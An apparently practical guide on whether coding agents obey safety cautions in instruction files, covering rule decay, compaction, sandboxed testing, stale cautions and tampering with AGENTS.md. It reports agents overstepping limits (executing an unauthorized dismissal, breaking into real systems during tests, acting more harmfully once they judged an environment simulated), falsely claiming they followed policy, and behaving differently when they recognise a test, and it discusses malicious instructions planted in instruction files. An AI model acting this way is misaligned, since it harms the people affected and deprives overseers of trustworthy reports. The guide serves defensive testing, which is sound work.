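- **A request overrode the policy.** One handbook allowed only two named people to authorize an involuntary dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss someone, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every run the researchers examined. In one run it searched for the required authorization, found none and went ahead anyway.
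- **The agent made a check but ignored the result.** Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 item. It was the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, but the model convinced itself that he was the finance controller and cleared the item.
- **The agent skipped a check.** Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted an insurance request without opening the lab report, which was one day too old. The date was in the file name.
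- **The agent reported that it had complied.** Nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook.

The 36.2% pass rate doesn't predict how well an agent will follow a short instruction file. The agent had to find and open the handbooks, which were PDF, Word or HTML documents, whereas the harness loads AGENTS.md at the start. A typical handbook was about 15,000 tokens long, and its rules depended on definitions and templates in other sections. The shop's rewritten caution is far shorter and can be understood on its own. The pass rate also combines many rules, so it doesn't measure how often an agent breaks any one rule.

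Panavas and colleagues suggest that a policy's influence fades with distance as the agent works. That is plausible, but they did not compare how well agents followed the same rule soon after reading it and much later. The runs averaged only about 30 tool calls, and the harness never had to summarize the conversation.

The failure patterns are more useful to the shop than the pass rate. The vice president's email resembles a message from a developer who is not a maintainer but wants a migration applied. The maintainer can use the agent's list of migrations under "Needs a maintainer" to see what to review, but the list does not prove that the agent left those migrations unapplied.

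### Competing text and earlier mistakes

Agents break rules for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for constraints in coding projects, distinguishes between rules the agent overlooked in a long context, rules it misunderstood, rules it set aside to get working code, and rules the harness removed from the context. Repeating a rule could help if the agent overlooked it or the harness removed it, but is less promising if the agent knew the rule and chose to break it.

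Overlooked rules are usually explained by other text competing for the model's attention. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in simulated debugging conversations. On the second turn, the agent opened a policy file with eight formatting rules. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for an incident report to which all eight rules applied.

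Mistral Large 3 followed a policy against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions declines over a session, while compliance with requirements holds steady. If so, a safety note that begins with "Do not" would become less reliable as the session goes on.

The detailed figures support a narrower conclusion. They cover only four of the twelve models, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. In the other three, much of the decline came from the rule against bullet points and, for Mistral, a rule against code blocks. Mistral still obeyed the ban on the word "however" in every report at turn 25, while Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag even at turn 5. Bullet points and code blocks suit incident reports, so the strength of the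 model's habit may matter more than whether the rule says "do" or "do not."

The content of the competing text also seemed to matter. Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud tools, roughly 10,000 tokens, to the context, and in two models also tested neutral descriptions of similar length. The neutral descriptions accounted for 38% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. A long session full of database errors might therefore weaken the shop's caution more than an equally long session about page layout, though nobody appears to have tested this.

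*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also suggests that session length is not the main problem. Coding agents broke rules in their system prompt more often when their environment pushed them toward a competing value, such as security over convenience. Violations also rose with the number of steps, but much less consistently.

Another possible cause is imitation. Everything an agent has written stays in its context, so a function without the marker becomes an example for the next one. Gamage notes that this could help explain why requirements last longer than prohibitions, because each correct response to a requirement leaves a visible example, while avoiding a bullet point leaves none. Neither study can isolate the effect. Imitation might explain the 55.0% compliance McMillan found after a first omission, but those sessions may have been more difficult from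 the start.

At the shop, the agent could imitate an authorized exception later, when it no longer applies. If a maintainer tells the agent to apply one migration to production, the context then contains an example of the agent doing so, and the agent might apply the next migration to production without being told to. Starting a new session after the exception would remove the example.

### When a summary drops the rule

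Compaction is a simpler cause because it may remove the rule from the context entirely. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a policy during a conversation, then a series of ordinary tasks, and then a request that the policy prohibited. One policy barred emails to anyone outside the company.

None of the seven models broke the policy with the full conversation in context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Violation rates by model ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

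Compliance after compaction depended on whether the summary kept the policy. In 81 compacted runs, agents never violated a policy that the summary kept, but violated 40% of those it dropped. Chen then edited summaries for GLM-5.1. The model broke the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. Length alone caused no violations in the same model, so the missing text was the cause.

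Compaction increased violations most for policies that a model would not follow without being told. Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific policies, such as a spending limit, and by 6 points for common safety norms. One of those norms was a ban on deleting data from a production database, for which violations rose by 14 points. A model might therefore avoid dropping the shop's customer table even without the instruction. Adding a column looks like ordinary work, so the agent depends more on the written instruction.

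These percentages probably overstate the risk in everyday use, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that preserved the policy rose from 23% to 88%. But repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports similar losses with Claude Code's own summarizing prompt. When Sonnet 4.6 used that prompt to summarize 20 real agent configurations, only 53% of the safety rules survived one round, and 10% survived five. The experiment summarized the text of the rules themselves, but Claude Code does not depend on the summary to preserve the root CLAUDE.md, because it loads that file again.

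### Which files come back after compaction

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains what Claude Code does with each source of instructions. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's advice on instructions that disappear after compaction.

| Where the caution is | After compaction in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| System prompt, including text added at launch | Unchanged |
| CLAUDE.md in the project root | Reloaded from disk |
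| Rule file with no path restriction | Reloaded from disk |
| Rule file for certain paths | Lost until the agent opens a matching file |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | Lost until the agent opens a file in that folder |
| Skill the agent has already used | Reloaded, up to 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total |
| Message typed by the developer | Lost unless the summary includes it |

This is another reason to keep the shop's caution in the root file. Suppose it is in db/CLAUDE.md. The agent opens a file in db, receives the caution and writes a migration. When the conversation fills up, compaction removes the caution. The agent may then run the migration command without opening another file in db, which would have reloaded the caution. Claude Code reopens up to five recently modified files after compaction, but Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist to the root file or removing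 its path restriction.

According to Claude Code's detailed documentation, rule files return after compaction unless they have path restrictions. The shorter comparison in Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* omits this exception, but it is safer to plan for it.

Claude Code reads the root file once and keeps that copy until compaction. If a maintainer adds a caution while a colleague's agent is working, the agent may not receive it for hours, even if the colleague has downloaded the change. Starting a new session is the simplest way to load it.

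The summary keeps developers' requests, errors and fixes, pending tasks and current work, but it may drop a warning from early in the conversation. Developers can make the summary more likely to include the warning by running `/compact` with an instruction to preserve it.

Anthropic mentions the root CLAUDE.md in its statement about reloading, so a team that has only an AGENTS.md should check that its safety note is also reloaded, for example by running `/compact` and asking the agent to quote the note.

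The evidence for Codex is weaker. According to a development note in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex, the program restores its full starting context on the next regular turn after compaction. That context includes the instruction files, so they probably return too, but the note does not mention AGENTS.md. Teams that use Codex should check this themselves.

### Repeating the caution during a session

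The file is reloaded only at compaction, and several current Claude models have million-token context windows, so an agent could work for a long time with the caution far back in its context. Repeating the caution during the session might help.

Chen provides the best evidence that restoring a lost rule reduces violations. When the harness put the exact policy back after every compaction, violations fell to zero in all seven models. This took about 47 tokens each time and did not make the agents overcautious. In a separate test with three models, agents with the restored policy completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the policy was part of the full conversation. The experiment does not show whether repeating a rule helps when it is still in context.

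Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. These intervals are based on how quickly each model began to use bullet points, so they are not a sensible schedule for repeating a warning about a database.

Reminders may work better when they are tied to an event. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that adds short reminders at particular moments, such as when an agent tries to finish with tasks still open, and limits how often each one appears. Its developers found that agents followed reminders noticeably more often when they arrived as user messages rather than system messages, but they give no figures. *Decision Context* (2026) likewise recommends adding some rules between tool calls, because the information that makes a rule relevant may not exist at the start. At the shop, the agent gets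 that information when it finds that a column is missing.

Claude Code can deliver this kind of reminder with a hook. The shop could set up a hook that adds the sentence "Leave production migrations for a maintainer" whenever the agent edits a file in the migrations folder. The hook has to return the sentence in a field called `additionalContext`, because ordinary printed output goes to a log that the model does not receive. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat important rules in long sessions, but did not test them. A reminder right after the edit would reach the agent before the migration has run.

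## Testing whether a caution works in a given project

No published study has measured how often an agent in the web shop's situation leaves the production database alone. Results from other projects are a rough guide at best, as McMillan found with the same rule in two codebases. The shop can learn more by running a small experiment in a copy of the project where a migration can do no harm. The shop gives the agent a task that makes a production migration tempting and compares what the agent does with and without the caution.

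### The foundation's five-run comparison

*Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) describes a test of this kind for the Agentic AI Foundation. Griffiths made two identical copies of teamxray, a VS Code extension, and added a twelve-line AGENTS.md to one. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent then did two tasks five times in each copy.

Griffiths first tried a single run per condition. On the harder task, the run with the file was 44% slower and cost 41% more. Over five runs, the median result was 9 to 10% better with the file, reversing the single-run result.

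The project also had two protected files, an install script and a build configuration. The agent touched neither file in any run, with or without AGENTS.md. If Griffiths had tested only the copy with AGENTS.md, the instructions would have seemed to protect them. Because the agent left both files alone even without the instructions on these tasks, the comparison can't show whether a warning would work when the agent has a reason to ignore it.

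### Decide what counts as a violation

The shop should define a violation before the first run. For the database caution, a violation could be any attempt to change the production database's structure or contents, whatever tool the agent uses.

Plannotator (2026), a software project's guide to testing instruction files, recommends recording compliance and task success separately, because an agent can fix the orders page and still break the rule. The shop should also record whether the agent wrote the migration, tested it and listed it under "Needs a maintainer," since an agent that gave up immediately would otherwise get a perfect compliance score.

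### Build a copy that is safe to damage

The copy runs in a container with two throwaway databases, one for tests and one that stands in for production and holds made-up customers. `PROD_DATABASE_URL` points to the stand-in, which has to accept migrations because a block would hide what the agent would otherwise have done. Dhuri, who tested rules files at security boundaries, could not compare unblocked behavior across three conditions because a script error applied a blocking filter in two of them.

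*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* describes useful precautions for such a copy. The test harness cut off access to GitHub, removed the links to remote repositories, deleted access tokens and blocked `git push`. It also removed later commits so the agent could not look up the solution. Credentials are easy to overlook. Dhuri accidentally left four vendors' API keys in every agent's environment, and one agent printed them all.

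Before starting the agent, someone should try to reach the real database and the internet from inside the container. Telling the agent that it is offline does not replace this check. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

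### Choose a task that tempts the agent

In the test, the orders page could crash because the stand-in database lacks a column. The agent can write a migration and test it locally, but the "live" page will keep failing its check until someone applies the migration to the stand-in. The prompt should ask for a fix to the crash without mentioning migrations, because a direct request to apply one would override the caution. The agent should also have the same access it would have in a developer's ordinary session.

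A few trial runs without the caution will show whether the task is tempting enough. If the agent never touches the stand-in, the caution has nothing to prevent. The shop needs to repeat this check for each agent it uses. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted had mixed results for only one agent. The other either always solved the task or never did, which left little room to see an effect.

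One task also represents only a small part of the shop's work. A second task could be removing an old column, and a third could be correcting bad customer records. The same paper recommends adding tasks rather than repeats, but its simulation suggests that repeats help too. Going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

### Prepare three versions of the file

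The first version is the shop's normal instruction file. The second removes only the caution, because removing the whole file would test the effect of everything in it. Without this comparison, the shop could credit the caution with behavior the agent would have shown anyway. In *Precedent or Intent?*, the comparison made the effect of a written rule clear, because no run without guidance adopted the new convention.

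The third version replaces the caution with neutral text of the same length, such as a paragraph on how the shop chose its name. This checks whether any extra text would have the same effect. It might, since random rules did as well as carefully chosen ones in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) used a similar control with a simulated financial agent. Repeating a legal notice at every step changed the agent's behavior only slightly, while repeating its instructions had an effect about ten times as large.

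The shop then needs to confirm that the agent received the right version. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the `InstructionsLoaded` hook can log which files Claude Code loads, when and why, so it suits unattended runs. For Codex, Simplified Guide describes `codex debug prompt-input`, a command that prints the assembled context without contacting the model. Printing the context is more direct than asking the model to summarize its instructions.

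The caution can also leak into the versions that should lack it:

- A CLAUDE.md without the caution may still import an AGENTS.md that contains it.
- Claude Code's automatic notes are shared by all working copies of a repository on one machine. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY=1` turns them off.
- A developer's personal instruction file may contain a similar rule. A fresh configuration folder for each run keeps it out.

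Claude Code's `--safe-mode` disables hooks, skills and connections to outside tools as well as the instruction file, according to Anthropic's *Debug your configuration*. A difference in behavior with the flag on may therefore not be due to the file.

### Run fresh sessions and score the logs

Each run should start in a new session with a fresh copy of the repository and both databases. Alternating the three versions is safer than finishing one before starting the next, because an update partway through would then affect all three.

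The agent's final message is poor evidence of compliance. Panavas and colleagues found that agents sometimes claimed to have followed the handbook when they had not. The best record for the shop is the stand-in database's log of the statements it received, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

Searching the agent's command log for `make migrate` would miss a migration run through direct SQL or a Python script. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its own audit, which counted calls to a file-editing tool but could not detect the same edit made through the shell. Comparing the database's structure before and after a run is a useful second check, though it misses a migration the agent applied and then reversed. The code diff shows whether the agent wrote the migration it was supposed to leave for a maintainer.

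### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the agent violates the caution with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
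|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, which raises the limit for 30 clean runs to 11.6%.

To find how many clean runs a target requires, divide log 0.05 by log(1 − target) and round up. A target of 1% requires 299 runs. Smaller tests easily miss rare violations. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) calculates that 96 runs have a 38% chance of missing an event that happens 1% of the time.

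Even a 1% rate may be too high for customer records. If agents at the shop faced this situation 100 times a year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one violation.

A larger test may be affordable. Dhuri's three-step tasks in small repositories cost about $0.78 each in Claude Code, so 299 similar runs would cost about $230. Runs in a large repository would cost more.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same task share a prompt, a codebase and a stand-in database. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that gives the same formula for robot trials, warns about this kind of shared set-up. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cautions against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. So 299 clean runs of the orders-page task put an upper limit on the violation rate for that task only, and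 the agent could violate the caution more often on a different one.

### Invented results for the web shop

The counts below are invented. Each row shows one possible outcome of 30 runs with each version of the file, and each cell gives the number of runs with a violation.

| Invented outcome | With the caution | Without it | With neutral text | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 11 | 10 | The caution very probably helps on this task |
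| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | The task gave the caution nothing to prevent |
| C | 4 | 11 | 5 | Any extra text might explain most of the drop |
| D | 10 | 11 | 10 | There is no sign that the caution helps |

If the caution worked no better than neutral text, a gap as large as the one in outcome A, 0 violations against 10, would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. But the true violation rate with the caution could still be as high as 9.5%. Outcome B also has no violations in the first column, but it gives the shop no reason to credit the caution.

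A single violation in the first column would raise the upper bound from 9.5% to 14.9%. It would also show that the agent can run a production migration with the caution in its context, which may matter more to the shop than the exact rate.

After a violation, the shop can use the records to help decide what to change. If the loading log shows that the caution was missing, the shop should fix the caution's location before changing its wording. If the caution was present, another instruction may have contradicted it, or the agent may have changed the database in a way the wording did not cover. If violations occur only late in long runs, a reminder just before the migration step is worth testing.

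The shop could use the same set-up to compare its original 12-word caution with the longer version, but thirty runs of each would reveal only a large difference. Telling a 10% violation rate from a 2% rate would take well over 100 runs of each.

### How a test can mislead

A short task can miss the kind of decline that McMillan found over a session, so the shop should include a version in which the agent does substantial other work before it discovers the missing column. The shop can also trigger compaction partway through. Plannotator suggests adding realistic distractions, such as outdated documentation or a failing test.

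A model or harness update can change a test's result even if the team changes nothing. McMillan could not fairly compare Claude Opus 4.7 with the other models because its sessions ran on a different version of Claude Code. Dhuri started Codex without naming a model, so Codex used its default instead of the planned one. Each run's record should include the harness version and the model that actually responded.

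Some violations leave no trace in the records a team normally keeps. A diff would not show that an agent had read customer records, for example, so testing a rule against reading them requires a log of database queries. Scripts that check for violations also need to be tested on known violations if a language model wrote them, as with those Voria and colleagues used. A harmless marker like McMillan's can show that a file influences the agent, but not that the agent will obey a ban.

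Finally, the agent may recognize the test and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found little effect in open-weight reasoning models and others in which models behaved more safely when they recognized a test. Looking for statements such as "this is a test" is not enough to detect recognition, because a model may recognize an evaluation without mentioning it (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026).

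An agent that recognizes a test could also violate the caution more often. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. An agent that suspects the shop's production database is fake might be more willing to change it. Realistic data and a host name without "mock" in it would remove some clues. The programs that run the test should stay outside the container, because some of Dhuri's agents found such programs by listing the running processes.

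### When to test again

The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, rewrites the caution or makes a major change to the rest of the file. Harness updates also matter because they can change what the agent receives. For example, before version 2.1.211, Claude Code loaded some project rules even when the developer had excluded them. A few runs after a routine update can catch an obvious failure, but five clean runs prove little, as the table shows. A violation or near miss in daily work is a good reason to add a test task based on it.

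Repeat tests should include the version without the caution. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* gives similar advice for skills, noting that if a newer model passes the tests without the skill, the skill may no longer be necessary. A database caution should be removed less readily. If a new model leaves the stand-in alone in 30 runs without the caution, its true violation rate could still be 9.5%, and keeping the caution adds only 90 words to the file.

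## Keeping the file accurate and safe from tampering

A caution that passes every test can still become wrong when the project changes. The authority that made it useful then makes it harmful, because an agent will usually follow an outdated caution even when the code contradicts it.

### When the file and the code disagree

Xu and Wu measured this effect in October 2026 in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. In each project, the code followed one set of conventions and the instruction file required another, as happens when a team changes its practice without updating the file. For example, every module might report progress through a logging library while CLAUDE.md still called for `print`. Each feature involved four or five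 such choices. For every kind of choice, some projects reversed which convention was in the code and which was in the file, so a model's preference for one convention could not explain the results.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project four times, twice with the files unchanged and twice with one sentence added, for 320 runs in all.

| Outcome | Claude Code | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI, with sentence |
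|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code (the rest matched neither). Claude Code named the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 final replies, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. One reply listed existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md," as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of them.

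Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, since the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. A simpler explanation also fits the results: agents may find a written rule easier to follow than a pattern in code. Putting the same outdated line in a README, which the agent would receive as tool output, would help separate the two explanations.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 39 trials, agents followed a written standard on every decision where the code contradicted it. The paper does not establish why. A further experiment measured how often agents chose the better of two coding practices when the existing code already used it. They did so in 100% of decisions with a correct standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with a wrong one. A wrong standard was worse than none because it stopped agents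 from learning the better practice from the code.

### What the one-sentence remedy might do to a caution

The added sentence goes in the developer's personal instruction file. It tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a repository's documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. With the sentence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the tests passed in every run.

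This works well when the file is out of date. But teams also write rules to keep agents from doing what the existing code does. The web shop might still have an old deployment script that migrates production automatically, and the caution in its instruction file might be the only record that the team has abandoned the practice. An agent with the added sentence could decide the script takes precedence over the caution.

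Xu and Wu did not test this, so the risk is an inference. In all 40 projects the file was the outdated source, and the choices concerned how to write code, not whether to run a dangerous command. But a new policy can look the same to an agent as an outdated one, because both conflict with the code. A sentence that makes agents follow the code instead of the file in one case will probably do so in the other. The inference is strongest for rules about coding style and weaker for the database caution, since an agent may not treat running a migration as a "convention."

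Instruction files often contain rules that the existing code breaks. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. They confirmed that existing code broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day a developer wrote them. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One team banned a user-interface library it was removing. The code imported the library 132 times when the team wrote the rule and 74 times when the researchers last checked. An agent that followed the majority of the code would have worked against the removal.

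Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such rules as goals and stating the current exceptions. The shop could add this line to its caution: "Some older scripts still migrate production automatically. Do not run or copy them." This would explain the mismatch and give the agent less reason to treat the caution as outdated.

Developers who use the added sentence could also word it to exempt any line that forbids an action or requires approval, although nobody appears to have tested that wording. The team can't easily check for the exemption, because the sentence is in a personal file on each developer's machine.

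### A stale ban produces no error

An agent often discovers that a path or command is outdated when it tries to use it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real outdated lines: a test command, the location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component. Over 732 runs, they had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs in the affected projects with each line left as it was, corrected or removed.

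| Outdated line | Runs that used the old path when the line was outdated | When corrected | When removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version they had. The tasks didn't require the outdated code location, so it had no effect. The outdated test command caused the most trouble because it named a folder that no longer existed. It ran no tests, but the shell reported success because the agents had passed the output through another program to shorten it. Sonnet's first check of the fix tested nothing in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command.

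The agents recovered from almost all of these problems within a few steps, but they mentioned the mismatch in the final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path. No agent edited the file or suggested correcting the line. The reporting rate was much lower than Claude Code's 79 of 80 in the coding conventions study. One possible reason is that an outdated convention affects the code the agent delivers, while an outdated path is a problem it has already worked around by the time it writes its reply. A team therefore can't rely on agents to report outdated lines.

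An outdated ban is worse in this respect, because it may never cause even a temporary failure. The shop's rewritten caution identifies the production database as "the one in `PROD_DATABASE_URL`." Suppose the team moves its customer records to a new database, stores the new address in `ORDERS_DB_URL`, and keeps the old variable for a retired server. An agent can obey the caution by leaving the retired server alone and still add a column to the live database. No command fails, and the agent has no reason to mention the caution in its reply.

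The shop's original 12-word caution would survive this change because it doesn't name a variable. Precise wording helps an agent recognize the danger today, but it also gives the team more to keep up to date. The shop can reduce the risk by defining the database by its contents first and its variable second:

```
Do not change the database that holds live customer records,
currently the one in `ORDERS_DB_URL`. This applies under any
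other name or address too.
```

Permissions can also go stale. The rewritten caution lets agents use `make migrate-test` without asking. If a developer later points that command at a database copy that the whole company shares, the instruction file will let agents change that copy without asking. Whenever someone edits a permitted command, the team should check what it now does.

Correcting an outdated line is usually better than deleting it, and deleting it is better than leaving it in place. Sonnet needed about 5.8 tool calls per run with the correct test command, compared with 7.8 with either the outdated command or none. Deleting an outdated caution makes sense only when the danger itself has gone.

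### How often teams neglect these files

Several studies have counted how many instruction files developers write and then leave unchanged. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined companies' private repositories. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) looked at 100 popular open-source projects. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) followed the history of 155 AGENTS.md files. The table also includes new figures from two studies of open-source repositories discussed earlier.

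| Study | Files examined | Share with no later change on record |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files of all kinds in company repositories | 73.8% |
| *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* | AGENTS.md files | 50% |
| Shanto and colleagues | Instruction files in four formats | 40.4% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Claude Code instruction files | 33.0% |
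| dos Santos and colleagues | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files | 24% |

The wide range probably reflects differences in the projects and in the ages of their files. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues covered only about 14 months and included settings files, which may need fewer changes than instructions. The figure from Shanto and colleagues is the share of files with a single recorded change, and their records may be incomplete. They also point out that a file with few changes isn't necessarily out of date. But all 24 neglected projects that dos Santos and colleagues found were still active, and two had received more than 1,500 commits since their instruction files were created.

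Direct checks of accuracy are more reassuring. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) used an existing documentation checker to look for names in instruction files that had been in the code when the file was first committed but had since disappeared. It flagged at least one name in 23.0% of 356 repositories, but only 1.27% of the 18,048 names it verified. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names and found that 32 were outdated. The true share of affected repositories could be lower than 23.0% because of the false positives, or higher because the check missed names that developers added to the files later.

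Instruction files are no worse than ordinary documentation in this respect. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the same checker had earlier found outdated references in the documentation of 28.9% of 918 projects. Ghimire and Damian estimate that 2.2% of the file and folder references in instruction files are wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs.

These studies mostly checked names and paths, so they provide little evidence about whether a ban still covers the right danger. Cautions may be especially likely to outlive their purpose because teams add them more readily than they remove them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a survey in which 78% of developers had changed their rules to correct an AI error, most often by adding a prohibition. Shanto and colleagues counted 116 added security headings and 18 deleted ones in the change histories they studied.

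Other configuration mistakes make upkeep harder. dos Santos and colleagues compiled six kinds of mistake from 14 articles and found at least one in 91 of the 100 files they studied. The most common was repeating rules that a formatter or style checker already enforces, which they confirmed in 58 files. Deleting those rules leaves the team with less to keep accurate. They also confirmed that 14 files referred to another document without explaining when to read it.

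### Catching a stale caution

The best time to correct a caution is in the same change that makes it wrong. Ghimire and Damian found that developers had fixed 61% of outdated path references by the end of the study, about three-fifths of them in the commit that moved the code. References that developers missed then tended to stay wrong, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days when checked. The shop should therefore update its caution in the pull request that renames the database.

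A short script can remind whoever makes that change. Treude and Baltes note that a simple search for missing names can run automatically with a project's tests. The shop already knows which names its original rewrite depends on, so its version can be even simpler:

```
for name in PROD_DATABASE_URL migrate-test; do
  if ! git grep -qF "$name" -- . ':!*.md' ':!ci/check-caution.sh'
  then
    echo "AGENTS.md names $name, but the code no longer does"
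    exit 1
  fi
done
```

The search skips Markdown files and the script itself because both contain the names it searches for. It would catch a deleted variable but not the retired server, because `PROD_DATABASE_URL` would still appear in the code. Only someone who knows where the live data is can check for that.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests running documented commands in a clean environment and checking that paths exist. Its author had a review checklist with 35 rules under a header that still gave the count as 29. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a complex codebase where outdated documents misled agents at least twice. Its developers added a check at the start of each session that warns the agent when code has changed but the matching document hasn't. A similar warning would also help with the shop's database settings.

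Someone also has to be responsible for reviewing the caution. Shanto and colleagues found that the typical instruction file had a single author, but on average only 18.8% of files in each format named an owner or contact. They recommend reviewing the relevant instructions after an agent's mistake, after a related change to the repository, and periodically. They also recommend checking whether the instructions contributed to a mistake before adding a rule in response. At the shop, the database maintainers are the obvious owners, and they should also keep MAINTAINERS.md current so that agents don't refer a migration to someone who has left.

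### Whoever can edit the file can direct the agent

A malicious instruction has the same authority as an honest caution in the same file, so the instruction hierarchy offers little protection once an attacker's text is in a file that the harness treats as trusted. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) makes this argument about skill files, and it applies equally to AGENTS.md. An attacker could also expose the database just by deleting the shop's caution or narrowing what it covers.

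Teams should therefore control changes to instruction files at least as strictly as changes to code. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file assigns people to parts of a repository:

```
AGENTS.md             @web-shop/maintainers
AGENTS.override.md    @web-shop/maintainers
CLAUDE.md             @web-shop/maintainers
.claude/              @web-shop/maintainers
/.github/CODEOWNERS   @web-shop/maintainers
```

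This only requests a review from the owners, so the shop also has to turn on the branch setting that requires their approval. The last line matters because anyone who could change the list of owners without review could remove the protection. If the instruction file imports text from other files, those need owners too.

Human review is especially important because many security tools ignore these files. *SkillGate* (2026) notes that ordinary supply-chain scanners look for dangerous code and known malicious packages, and do not process Markdown instructions. Reviewers should read the raw text, since it is closer to what the model receives than the formatted page is. They should check deletions as carefully as additions, and ask whether each change gives agents a new permission or removes a limit. Changes proposed by an agent need the same review, even if the agent was only asked to tidy the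 file.

Approval before merging doesn't protect a developer who runs an agent on an unmerged branch, because the harness loads the instruction files in the working copy, including any the branch has changed. Before starting an agent on an outside contributor's pull request, a developer at the shop should compare the branch's instruction files with those on the main branch.

Before using an agent in a repository from an unfamiliar source, developers should read its instruction files and anything those files import. They should also keep production credentials out of the session. After downloading updates, they should check the files again, because a previously harmless file may have changed. For skills, *Towards Secure Agent Skills* recommends that the software show users what has changed and ask for approval again after substantial edits.

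Some harnesses also scan the files automatically. Barbaste and colleagues describe one, Hermes, that looks for signs of malicious instructions and blocks the whole file if it finds any. A false alarm could block a legitimate caution along with the rest of the file, so a team that uses such a scanner should check that its caution still reaches the agent.

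## Which cautions need enforcement outside the file

An agent can disobey a caution even if the caution is accurate, well placed and safe from tampering. A team can accept that risk for some dangers, but others need a gate, which blocks the action whatever the agent decides. Three widely reported accidents happened without such a gate, although only one clearly involved an agent disobeying an instruction in a project file.

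### Where the cautions were in three accidents

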